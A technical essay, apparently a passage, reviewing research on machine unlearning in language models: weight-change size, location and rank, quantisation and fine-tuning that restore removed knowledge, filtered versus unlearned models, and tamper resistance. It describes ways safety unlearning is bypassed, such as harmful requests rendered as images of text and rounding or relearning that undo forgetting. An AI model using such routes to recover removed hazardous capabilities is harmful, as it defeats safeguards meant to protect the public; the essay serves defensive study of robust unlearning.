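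A tiny weight change can have a large effect if it lines up with the activations, as the changes produced by training on a forget set do. A neuron responds according to the dot product of its pattern of weights and the incoming vector. If the two have 4,096 entries each and are unrelated, the dot product is typically about 1/64 of the product of their lengths. Adding a vector 1/64 as long as the pattern, pointing exactly along the incoming vector, changes the response by as much as its typical size. The cosine between the old and new patterns is still above 0.999.

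In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the location of weight changes in three models that process both images and text. They trained each model not to produce harmful answers, once with harmful text and once with harmful images. The objective combined gradient ascent on the harmful answers, training towards a fixed refusal, and a retain term. They trained only adapters with a maximum rank of 32, so their results don't show what rank the changes would otherwise have had.

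In all three models, the last layers, 24 to 31, received disproportionately large updates. The activations also changed mostly near the end. Their similarity score, where 1 means no change, stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and then dropped sharply. This looks like a patch near the output, but the refusal term makes the comparison with knowledge unlearning imperfect, since learning to refuse may require only a late change. Balaji and colleagues also report the norms of the updates without dividing by the norms of the original weights, so the profile doesn't show which layers changed most relative to their original weights.

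The unlearning was easy to get around by presenting harmful requests as images of text. The models trained on harmful text failed to refuse 58% to 69% of these requests, though a safety classifier judged only 16% to 39% of the replies unsafe.

Location alone did not explain how far the unlearning spread. Unlearning from text protected all three models well against a standard set of harmful images, but unlearning from images left two of them vulnerable to harmful text. The two kinds of training had similar layer profiles, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71, so the researchers concluded that the difference must lie in how the activations changed. This conclusion is reasonable, although at a correlation of 0.55, one profile explains only about 30% of the variation in the other.

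Their remedy is also evidence against a simple link between changing few locations and weak unlearning. They estimated which attention and MLP components mattered most for carrying the effect from one kind of input to the other, then trained only roughly the top 30% and froze the rest. With the best setting for each model, the classifier found no unsafe replies to the pictures of text. Changing fewer parts of the network made the unlearning harder to bypass, at least with prompts, but the study did not try to reverse it by fine-tuning.

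The loss may explain much of the late-layer pattern, because the training signal from a loss on the output or on the last layer's activations reaches the last layers most directly. Sondej and colleagues left RMU out of their layer-by-layer comparison because it changed only one layer in their experiments.

### Small changes near the output

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to care about location. A language model converts its final scores into probabilities, and small changes in the scores can change the probabilities a lot. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, lowering its score by 5 reduces the probability to about 6%. A rank-1 change to the final matrix could do this for a particular prompt, and a test of the model's answers would show near-total forgetting.

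They contrast this with changes spread over many layers. Write E₁ and E₂ for the changes to two successive layers, and ignore the nonlinear steps between them. The new network computes

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁) = W₂W₁ + E₂W₁ + W₂E₁ + E₂E₁.

The two middle terms are the effects of each change alone, and the last term is their interaction. Xu and colleagues argue that when small changes affect only a few layers, the separate effects dominate and the forgetting is reversible, but that when changes of similar size affect many layers, the interactions accumulate and the forgetting becomes irreversible.

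The size of the changes matters more than this summary suggests. In a 32-layer version of the identity example, with every change pushing in the same direction, changing each layer by 1% changes the output by about 37%, and the separate effects account for 32 of those 37 points. Changing each layer by 20% makes the output grow more than 300-fold, almost entirely through interactions. Interactions dominate only when the changes are both widespread and large. The formula describes how far the output moves, not how hard it would be to move it back.

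The experiments support the point about size better than the point about location. Xu and colleagues applied 100 unlearning requests in a row to the language model Yi-6B, using several methods and learning rates, and then fine-tuned it again on the forgotten text. One method trained the model on random tokens in place of the correct ones. The original model predicted 78.9% of tokens correctly on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

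| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.4% | 80.5% | 0.7% | 65.3% |
| 0.000005 | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

After unlearning, the three models appeared equally damaged. Brief fine-tuning completely restored two of them but had almost no effect on the third, which had been trained with much larger steps. Differences in activations distinguished the models before any relearning. In the parallel experiments with gradient ascent, the activations stayed close to the original model's under the gentler settings but moved far from them, across many layers, under the harshest one.

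The third model lost its general abilities along with the target knowledge, so it does not show successful removal. The other two models' recovery on the forget set is also weak evidence, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned them on that same text. The recovery of accuracy on the retain set is stronger evidence, because it suggests that most of the network had survived. Xu and colleagues measured activations and the sensitivity of the loss to each weight, but did not publish relative norms or layer profiles of ΔW, so their claim about changes near the output rests mainly on the theory.

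### What rounding shows about size

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. This is called quantisation, and it provides an unusual test of how large a weight change is. A simple version divides the weights into groups and rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step s:

rounded weight = s × round(w / s), with s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1),

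where N is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.08. With 4 bits, the step is 0.01. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0231 to 0.0238, both values round to 0.02 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the step is only 0.000625, and the two values stay distinct.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the Zhang and colleagues who introduced NPO) tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, using models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. For methods that included a retain term, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. In one case, gradient ascent with a retain term cut knowledge of the novels to 13% of its original level, and rounding brought it back to about 89%.

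This is better evidence of suppression than most relearning results, because rounding adds no information about Harry Potter.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning benchmarks typically use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less to avoid damaging the model, and the retain loss also discourages large changes. Meta trained Llama-3-8B with a peak rate of 0.0003, at least thirty times as high. The original and unlearned weights therefore stay so close that most of them round to the same values.

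Rounding erases most small weight changes but enlarges the rest. If a weight moves by a hundredth of a step, it has about a one in a hundred chance of crossing a rounding threshold and jumping by a whole step. Over a large matrix, this roughly preserves the average change but adds a lot of noise. How much of the unlearning survives then depends on whether the change is consistent enough across many weights to stand out from the noise, and the size of ΔW alone doesn't determine that.

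The results of a newer test fit the explanation that coarse rounding brings an unlearned model closer to its original, though the differences are small. Sondej and colleagues used NPO to make Llama-3.1-8B unlearn WMDP-Bio, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer only from 16.0% to 13.7%. Rounding to 4 bits then raised the unlearned model only to 14.0% but lowered the original to 14.7%, so the gap between them shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7. With 8-bit rounding the gap was 2.4 points. A model that had unlearned much more thoroughly with their own method, down to 2.0%, stayed at 1.9% after 4-bit rounding.

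*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes restricting unlearning to low-rank adapters, which allow a higher learning rate. The hypothesis is that concentrating the change in fewer directions moves individual weights far enough for the change to survive rounding. If so, lowering an update's rank can protect it against quantisation, but not necessarily against fine-tuning, which can learn to cancel a few strong directions.

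## Comparing unlearned and filtered models in weight space

The weight measurements so far compare an unlearned model with the model it came from. To explain why filtered models withstand more fine-tuning, researchers would also need to know how a filtered model differs from an unfiltered one. One would expect unlearning to leave a small change, concentrated in a few layers and directions. Filtering should produce a large difference, spread over the whole network and many directions, because the filtered and unfiltered models train on different text from the start of pretraining.

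As of December 2026, no published study appears to report the relative norm, layer profile and stable rank for both unlearned and filtered models. EleutherAI has compared how the two recover under fine-tuning, but its documentation for the *Deep Ignorance* models lists comparing unlearning with filtering, and studying internal differences between models, as future research. The expected contrast is therefore inferred from partial measurements. Even if it is correct, it may be weak evidence about forgetting, because two separately trained networks end up far apart in weight space whatever their data.

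### The evidence for a small change

The strongest evidence is about the size of unlearning updates. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured how far several methods moved the weights of Llama-3.2-1B to make it unlearn TOFU's fictional authors. The norm of the weight change was between 0.57 and 0.88 for gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU.

Chen and colleagues do not divide these figures by the norm of the original weights, but another of their results gives an upper bound on the ratio. Their own method sets selected weights to zero, and in one setting this change had a norm of 111.5. That is the norm of the deleted weights alone, so the norm of all the original weights is at least 111.5. The other four changes therefore had norms below 0.8% of the original norm, and by the same calculation, below 0.9% for the model with three billion weights.

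They don't report the reference model's distance, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Calculating it on TOFU would take little compute, since the original and reference models were both fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

Balaji and colleagues and Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found the largest changes in the later layers. *Behemoth* provides a partial measurement of rank. After unrestricted fine-tuning to change a single fact, the weight changes had an effective rank (another count of the directions that matter) below 40, out of a possible 256. Letting fewer layers change lowered the rank further, in some cases tenfold, and the edit still succeeded. Rank therefore depends on how much of the network can change, as well as on what the model has to forget.

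### Why separate training runs end up far apart

Suppose two models have weights W and W′ with the same norm. Then

‖W′ − W‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖W′‖² − 2⟨W, W′⟩,

where ⟨W, W′⟩ is the dot product of the two sets of weights. Dividing by ‖W‖² and taking the square root gives

relative norm = √(2(1 − cos)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between W and W′. Two unrelated vectors with D entries typically have a cosine of around 1/√D in size. For 6.9 billion weights that is about 0.00001, so the relative norm is almost exactly √2, or 1.41.

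If the weights are unrelated in every layer, the difference also covers the whole network, because each layer's share of it is proportional to that layer's squared norm. The difference between two random n×n matrices is another random matrix, with a stable rank of about n/4, or roughly 1,000 when n is 4,096. Trained matrices have some dominant directions, which would lower this figure, but it should stay far above 1, the value for a simple patch. Two models trained on identical data with different random seeds could therefore show a large, spread-out, high-rank difference that might be mistaken for an effect of filtering.

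Part of this distance has no effect on behaviour at all. An MLP can be written as W_out f(W_in x), where f acts on each hidden unit separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, then

W_out Pᵀ f(P W_in x) = W_out f(W_in x).

Reordering the rows of an MLP's first matrix and the columns of its second in the same way leaves the output unchanged. But if the rows are unrelated and have similar norms, a thorough reshuffle changes the first matrix by about 1.41 times its norm, and the same holds for the columns of the second. A shuffled copy of a model's MLPs is therefore as far from the original as an independently trained network would be, even though it retains all the original's knowledge.

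Researchers can match up the hidden units of two networks before subtracting one network's weights from the other's. This removes differences in the order of the units but not the other differences between runs. Starting both runs from the same random weights may also keep their final weights closer together. EleutherAI documents identical settings for all its pretraining runs but does not specify whether they shared their initial weights. It has released a randomly initialised model, so researchers could check whether the trained models still resemble it.

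### How much of the difference concerns the missing subject

The distance between a filtered and an unfiltered model combines the effect of the data with the random variation between runs. If the two are independent, their squares add up:

distance² ≈ (effect of the data)² + (variation between runs)².

Suppose two runs on the same data have a relative distance of 1.40, and a filtered and an unfiltered model have a distance of 1.41. The effect of the data is then √(1.41² − 1.40²), or about 0.17. That is at least 20 times the relative size of the unlearning updates on TOFU, but it raises the total distance by less than 1%, so it can't be detected from a single pair of models. The effect also includes what the filtered model learned from the text that replaced the deleted documents, so not all of it concerns the missing subject.

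Supplying a missing ability may require a weight change much smaller than the distance between the models. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without a training signal for moves made in check, when the player's king is under attack. The moves stayed in the models' input, but the models often proposed replies that left the king in check. Marosi and Antal then restored the missing signal and isolated the part of the weight change that it caused.

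In a model with 64 million weights, this part was 1.5% as large as the weights. Marosi and Antal added it to later checkpoints of the same run without further training. The models gave legal replies a total probability of 58% to 65% after this change. In models with 9.7 million weights, the same procedure raised the probability from 33–37% to 61–62%. The models could also learn the skill when only a single layer near the output or adapters of rank 4 or 16 were trained, although this took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as training every weight.

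A small, local, low-rank weight change can therefore give a model a skill it was never trained on, as one would expect for a model that had unlearned the skill. But the chess models that had never received the signal needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill as models that had learned and then lost it, even when both started from the same score. A small change may be enough in both cases, but finding it may take more training when the model never had the skill.

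The required change may be unusually small for chess, since a model can work out much of what it needs from how the pieces move in the rest of the game. When Marosi and Antal taught the models an arbitrary rule of similar difficulty, the models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens, and the resulting weight change did not work at other checkpoints. Facts from virology papers are probably in between, because general biology helps a model understand them but does not supply most of the details.

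### What a fair comparison would need

Models that share most of their training avoid much of the variation between separate runs. Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, trained 300 small language models this way, 100 at each of three sizes from 51 million to 355 million weights. At each size, they trained one model for the first 85% of training, then trained 100 copies of it, each on its own mixture of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. Because the copies all came from the same network, their hidden units did not need to be lined up afterwards.

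Biggs and colleagues trained four copies on each of the five mixtures that contained only one kind of text, which shows how much the weights vary when the data stay the same. They calculated each copy's weight change since the branching point and subtracted the average change. Copies trained on the same kind of text then had a cosine of 0.80 to 0.89, depending on model size, while copies trained on different kinds had a cosine close to zero. The kind of text accounted for 82% to 92% of the variance in the weights, so data can have a clear effect on the weights once the comparison controls for variation between runs.

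Filtering would probably leave a weaker trace in the weights than training on pure French or pure code, because those two are about as different as training data can be, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed less than a tenth of the documents. For the 80 copies trained on mixed text, the best formula for predicting a copy's weight change from its mixture explained only about 15% to 35% of the variance. The data also had less influence in larger models. Even repeats with the same early training and the same kind of text differed in their most likely next token 17% to 19% of the time.

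The differences between copies were small compared with the weights themselves, even when the copies finished training on completely different text. This suggests that much of the distance between a filtered and an unfiltered model comes from pretraining them separately, though the copies also had less time to diverge because they were trained separately for only 15% of training.

Comparing unlearning with filtering would require several weight differences, all measured the same way. The last column shows which ones the released *Deep Ignorance* models already provide.

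| Models to compare | What the difference contains | Available? |
|---|---|---|
| The unfiltered model and an unlearned copy | Unlearning | Yes, with circuit breakers |
| The unfiltered model and a copy fine-tuned on ordinary text | The usual movement during fine-tuning | No, but cheap to make |
| Two models from one pretraining checkpoint, with and without filtering in the annealing stage | Filtering during annealing, plus variation between annealing runs | Only with two different filters |
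| Two models pretrained on the same data with different seeds | Variation between whole runs | No |
| The unfiltered model and a fully filtered one | Filtering, plus variation between whole runs | Yes |

The copy fine-tuned on ordinary text should have the same number of steps, learning rate and trainable matrices as the unlearned one. If its weight changes are just as small, low in rank and concentrated in late layers, then these features are typical of brief fine-tuning and do not show that the forgetting was shallow.

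O'Brien and colleagues released two pairs of models. The models within each pair differ only in how their annealing data was filtered. One pair shares a checkpoint pretrained with the strong filter, and the other shares a checkpoint pretrained with the weak filter. In each pair, one model was then annealed with the strong filter and the other with the weak filter. Neither pair includes a model annealed on unfiltered data, so comparing the models shows only how the weights respond to a modest change in what the filter removes. The weight difference within a pair also gives a rough upper limit on the variation between annealing runs.

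A model with unfiltered pretraining and filtered annealing would isolate the effect of the filter better, but it would still contain knowledge of biology. EleutherAI reports that, on the version of WMDP-Bio in which a model rates each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36.1% before annealing and 36.3% after. A filter applied only during annealing would therefore have come too late to keep out most of what this test measures.

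No released *Deep Ignorance* models repeat a pretraining run with a new seed, but comparing the existing ones can partly substitute for that test. EleutherAI published one unfiltered model from the end of the main pretraining stage and three filtered ones, with filters it calls extra weak, weak and strong. If the missing text causes most of the distance between the filtered and unfiltered models' weights, a stronger filter should produce a greater distance. Roughly equal distances would suggest that variation between runs causes most of it.

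Repeating every run is much easier with small models. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes 160 models, each trained on either a complete text collection or one of 15 filtered versions of it, with five random seeds for each combination of data and architecture. All the collections were cut to the same size so that the amount of text would not explain the results. The study compared the models' behaviour, but the same design would work for weights.

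### Variation among reference models

A single filtered or retrained model is also a poor standard for judging unlearning, because another training run would produce a different model. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) therefore trained ten image classifiers from scratch without one of the ten classes in their data. They used the variation among these models as the acceptable range and trained an eleventh model to check that range.

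Their main measure compares activations at the layer before the output. Let each row of X contain one model's activations for one image, and let Y contain the other model's activations for the same images. The similarity, called centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖_F ‖YYᵀ‖_F).

The matrix XXᵀ records how similar the model's activations are for each pair of images. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change this matrix, so it doesn't change CKA either, though it can change the distance between two models' weights.

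Five of the seven unlearning methods succeeded by the usual tests, reducing accuracy on the forgotten class to almost zero while keeping accuracy on the other classes above 96%. But on images of the forgotten class, no unlearned model had an average CKA above 0.63 with the retrained models, while pairs of retrained models typically had a CKA of 0.78 to 0.84. The original model averaged 0.58, and four of the seven methods averaged less than that, so they had moved the activations further from those of the retrained models.

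Yong and colleagues used six measures in total. Of the 42 combinations of method and measure, 40 fell outside the range of the retrained models and two were inconclusive. The eleventh retrained model was inside the range on five measures and inconclusive on the sixth.

Two of the measures are less convincing than CKA. Both are cosines between two average shifts in activations, from the original model to each of two other models. On images from the remaining classes, pairs of retrained models scored between 0.44 and 0.65. But three unrelated vectors of equal length would give about 0.5, because both shifts subtract the same original vector. The scores may therefore reflect little more than different numberings of the hidden units.

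The researchers also fine-tuned the models on just five images of the forgotten class. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90% accuracy on that class, after 44 to 48 passes through the images. Models unlearned with the SSD method needed only 25 to 35 passes, and two of the three unlearned with the POUR-D method needed 15 or 16. But models unlearned with the Amnesiac method never reached 90%, although their CKA with the retrained models was only 0.09. An unlearned model can evidently be very different from a retrained one without being easy to restore.

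*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar gap between scores and activations in models that process images and text. Of 170 unlearned models that still worked well on the retain set, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model's scores, but only 11 had moved closer to its activations, none by more than 2.2%. Depending on the experiment, the median unlearned model was 13% to 31% further from the retrained model's activations than the original model was.

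Both studies measured activations rather than weights, and Yong and colleagues used classifiers far smaller than a language model. Their use of several retrained models would also work for comparing weights, but at the scale of the *Deep Ignorance* models, each one would take days to pretrain.

### When the order of training matters

Developers usually train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that this limits unlearning methods that use only gradients from the forget set, because these methods have no information about the training order. If such a method gives different results for two models trained on the same data in different orders, it can't make both match the same reference model.

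They prove this for gradient ascent in linear regression. Suppose two models learned the same datasets in opposite orders, and their weights differ by Δ₀. After t steps of unlearning, the difference is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

where X contains the k examples in the forget set, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that lies in directions used by the forget set. If the difference grows by 10% per step, a gap of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps. The models' predictions also move apart exponentially, so at some point at least one of them must be far from the reference.

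Yu and colleagues tested the idea on language models with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, covering general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last. They then used gradient ascent, NPO or a simplified version of NPO, all without a retain term, to unlearn the refusals in every version.

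In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first and by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Unlearning was slowest for the most recently learned material in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy also varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of learning.

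Even the same unlearning method can look shallow or thorough depending on the order in which the model was trained. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two ways of agreeing to each unsafe request and then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of them. In four of the six training orders they tried, only the targeted wording became unlikely, while in the other two the alternative wording did too.

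The impossibility result doesn't cover methods with a retain term, and most methods used in practice have one. The experiments also don't include a retrained model, so they show that unlearned models diverge from one another but not how far each one is from the retrained model it is meant to match.

For a model trained in stages, "the model trained without the forget set" doesn't fully specify the target, because it leaves out the order of the remaining data. The *Deep Ignorance* models, for example, were trained on most of their scientific papers during annealing, at the end of training. A filtered model trained on the same documents in a different order would be an equally valid reference, and its weights could be quite different.

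## Whether weight measurements predict tamper resistance

The size of the weight change in a language model is a poor guide to how well it resists relearning, and a very large change can leave all of the model's knowledge in place. In experiments on small image classifiers, models that ended up further from the original did resist relearning better, as we would expect if unlearning is easy to reverse because it barely moves the weights.

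### Distance in image classifiers

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for the prediction in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights, on 50,000 small images in ten classes, then tried to remove the influence of 500 aeroplane images. They compared every result with a reference model trained without those 500 images.

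The experiment used unusual aeroplanes because a classifier recognises typical ones whether or not it saw them in training. The reference model recognised just under half of the unusual ones, and several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level.

Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 forgotten images. Accuracy on those images rose back to nearly 100% in models unlearned with circuit breakers, random labels or SCRUB, a method that pushes the outputs for forget-set images away from the original ones. The reference model stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the retain set alone can't have taught the models to recognise the images, and the unlearned models must have kept that knowledge. TAR, which is meant to make unlearned models resist fine-tuning, gave no extra protection.

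The researchers measured how far each unlearning method moved the weights from their original values. The methods that failed most clearly moved them only a little. Two methods that resisted tampering better moved them further. Both fine-tune the model on the retain set with a penalty that shrinks the weights.

A second measurement, linear mode connectivity, looks at the models that lie between the two. Take the original weights W and the unlearned weights W′, and mix them in varying proportions:

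W(t) = (1 − t)W + tW′, with t between 0 and 1.

The two models are linearly connected if the mixtures work about as well as the models at either end. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, define this with the loss L:

L(W(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(W) + tL(W′) for every t.

If the loss rises above this line, there is a barrier between the models. Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between the original and the reference model, although both started from the same random weights. They also found barriers for the two more resistant unlearning methods, but not for SCRUB.

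A barrier between two models does not prove that they contain different knowledge. For example, reversing the sign of every weight in a two-layer linear network leaves its output unchanged, but halfway between the two versions every weight, and therefore every output, is 0.

### Moving the weights on purpose

The unlearning methods differ in many ways besides distance, so the correlation could have another cause. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed three methods that push the original and unlearned models apart:

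- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise has a norm of about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set and rewards distance directly, using loss = L(R) − λ‖W′ − W‖.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) trains on the retain set while raising the loss of the model halfway between the original and the new one, which creates a barrier.

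The first two methods resisted relearning much better than the existing ones did. CBFT created a barrier but moved the weights less, and it was less resistant in the main experiments. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than a barrier does. Weight Distortion worked after a single pass through the retain set. The model then recognised 43.5% of the forgotten images, and relearning raised this only to 61%.

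This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show that distance itself provides the protection. Neither Weight Distortion nor Weight Dist Reg uses the forget set. Both disrupt the whole network and rebuild what can be relearned from the retain set, which amounts to a shortened form of retraining, so the distance may only reflect how much they destroyed.

That would also make the methods hard to transfer to language models. The retain set for a language model is the rest of its pretraining data, and repairing heavy damage could require repeating much of pretraining. Even in the classifiers, the most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on new images. The best settings also varied, and Weight Dist Reg no longer resisted relearning when the researchers used the same settings on a network twice the size. On a set of larger images, relearning brought accuracy on the forgotten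 images to 74% with Weight Dist Reg and 79% with Weight Distortion, compared with 93% for SCRUB and 64% for the reference model.

Rounding the weights of some language models restores much of what they have unlearned, but when Siddiqui and colleagues rounded the classifiers' weights, the forgotten images did not come back. The researchers suspect this is because language models have so many weights that unlearning changes each one very little.

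### Distance in language models

Chen and colleagues tested the distance measure on language models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. They scored each model by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete when given the beginning. A score of 1 means the model can produce the whole answer without being given any of it. They then fine-tuned each model for one pass over the forget and retain sets and recorded how much the score rose.

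The averaged results omit the reference model's distance from the original model, but the results for each forget set include it. For Llama-3.2-1B, that distance was 2.8 to 3.3, compared with 0.3 to 1.3 for models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO or RMU. Unlearning therefore changed the weights less than retraining did, as the simple account predicts.

Weight distance fails to predict tamper resistance when the distances are larger. Two pruning methods, which set selected weights to zero, moved the same model's weights a distance of 111 to 122 from the original, at least 34 times as far as the reference model's. Yet the pruned models regained more of the forgotten answers than the reference model learned from the same fine-tuning. The reference model differed from the original by less than 2% of the norm of its weights, so a model can be close to the original and still resist relearning.

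Random noise is an even clearer counterexample. Chen and colleagues added noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, moving them by 404, nearly as far as their own pruning method had moved the model (443). A predictor based on distance would have rated the noisy model as highly resistant, yet the model had lost almost none of its knowledge. It still answered 56.2% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 58.3% before. Fine-tuning on the retain set didn't raise the score, because there was hardly anything to recover.

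Linear mode connectivity was no better at predicting tamper resistance. Chen and colleagues checked 46 unlearned versions of the one-billion-parameter model for a barrier between each version and the original. They found no barrier for 42 of them, including models that relearned at very different rates. The other four all came from one pruning method.

Cheng and Amiri instead looked for barriers between unlearned models and a retrained one. On measures of forgetting, most methods did not connect smoothly to the retrained model; NPO was the exception. This suggests that unlearning usually arrives at a different kind of solution from retraining, but it doesn't show which is harder to reverse. They also found that connected models can differ in important ways. Along one path between two RMU models, a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100 while the scores for forgetting and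 general knowledge stayed almost the same.

### Which weights change

Chen and colleagues argue that tamper resistance depends more on which weights change than on how far they move. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so fine-tuning on the retain set can't move weights whose input is active only on forget-set text. Any change that unlearning made to those weights will remain.

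Their forget–retain alignment gap measures whether a change is concentrated on such weights. For a weight Wᵢⱼ that reads input j, write fⱼ and rⱼ for the typical size of that input on forget-set and retain-set text. The importance of the weight for each set is

Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| fⱼ / rⱼ and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ / fⱼ.

If D contains the squared change to every weight, then

alignment gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

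Suppose a layer has two weights of equal size. The first multiplies an input that is three times as active on the forget set as on the retain set, and the second multiplies an input with the opposite pattern. Changing only the first weight gives a gap of 0.88, changing only the second gives −0.88, and changing both equally gives 0. Doubling a change does not change the gap, because a cosine does not depend on length.

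Chen and colleagues compared the two predictors on 30 models, using five unlearning methods, three forget sets and two model sizes. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and how much a model regained. A perfect predictor of resistance would score −1.

| Models | Distance | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| One billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| Three billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 |
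| All except those made with Chen and colleagues' own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The last row matters because Chen and colleagues' own method prunes weights with a high F and a low R, so it is bound to score well on the gap. The correlation barely weakens without that method, but the remaining models include those made with the other pruning method, which also have much higher gaps and recover less than most of the rest. Among the 18 models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO or RMU, the published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.1 for the gap and 0.4 for distance. Neither is useful, and the second has the wrong sign. The gap separates pruning from ordinary unlearning but doesn't predict which ordinary method will last longest, a limit that Chen and colleagues largely acknowledge.

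A comparison between the two pruning methods is better evidence that location matters. At almost the same distance, about 120, extraction strength rose during relearning by 0.049 in the model pruned according to F and R, and by 0.144 in the other model. The model pruned according to F and R had also lost more of its general ability, scoring 0.37 compared with 0.50, so some of its resistance may reflect damage.

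When Chen and colleagues instead matched their method with RMU on general ability, the pruned models regained 1.9 to 4.9 times less. The protection was still temporary. After ten passes over the forget and retain sets, extraction strength reached 0.75 for the pruned model and almost 1 for RMU, compared with 0.37 for the reference model, which was learning the answers for the first time.

### Forgetting without changing the stored facts

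In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning works best when it changes exactly the weights that store a fact. They chose in advance which weights would store the facts. This is a different group from the Lee and colleagues who transplanted activations between models.

They first fine-tuned two language models, with seven and eight billion weights, on 90% of TOFU. Then they trained each model on the remaining 10% but allowed only a random tenth of its MLP value vectors to change, so everything it learned in this step had to be stored there. Finally, they made each model unlearn that 10% in two ways, by changing either those value vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

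Changing the correct value vectors gave almost the same result as changing random ones. An area under a curve summarises the trade-off between forgetting the target and retaining everything else, with higher values being better. For NPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the area was 0.619 with the correct value vectors and 0.625 with the random ones. Over five random seeds, the difference was not statistically significant for any of the four unlearning methods. Training the MLPs to reproduce the reference model's outputs layer by layer gave a similar result.

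Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that unlearning does not require changing one fixed set of weights. Their evidence is convincing for the model's outputs, but the conclusion may not hold for tamper resistance, which they did not test. In the models where other weights were changed, the value vectors that had learned the facts stayed exactly the same, so unlearning could only suppress those facts. The same was true of Deeb and Roger's test model, which quickly relearned the birth years stored in its frozen layers.

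The study therefore weakens the case for using location to measure whether forgetting succeeded. It doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because their gap depends on when a weight's input is active, not on whether the weight stores the fact.

### A large change that forgets nothing

Reordering an MLP's hidden units changes its weights but not its output, and attention has a similar symmetry, which poses a more basic problem for all these measurements. An attention component decides how much one token should draw on another by comparing a query with a key. If x and z are the vectors of the two tokens, the score is

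score = (W_Q x) · (W_K z),

where W_Q is the query matrix and W_K is the key matrix. Multiplying the first by α and dividing the second by α leaves the score the same:

(αW_Q x) · (W_K z / α) = (W_Q x) · (W_K z).

Multiplying W_Q by α and W_K by 1/α leaves the model's answers unchanged. The weight changes are (α − 1)W_Q and (1/α − 1)W_K. For α = 8, their relative norms are 7 and 0.875, compared with less than 0.01 for typical unlearning on TOFU. Each change is a multiple of the original matrix, so it has the same rank and stable rank. Rescaling every layer extends the changes across the whole network. A model can therefore forget nothing even when the size, location and rank of its weight changes suggest a thorough intervention.

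*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* had already used such symmetries in 2017 to criticise the theory that networks generalise better if the loss is flat around their weights. Rescaling the weights can make the loss steeper or flatter without affecting what the network does.

It can also change how fast a network learns. Suppose the output depends on the product of two numbers, p = qk, and training needs to raise p. A gradient step changes q in proportion to k, and k in proportion to q, so a small step raises p in proportion to q² + k². If q and k are both 1, the sum is 2. If q is 8 and k is 1/8, the product is still 1 but the sum is about 64, so the same step size raises p about 32 times as much. In a real network, steps that are too large can also overshoot and slow learning down.

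Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use the theory of optimisation to explain why distance is a weak defence. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps that the best gradient method needs to get within ε of the minimum grows roughly as

steps ≈ √(2Ld² / ε),

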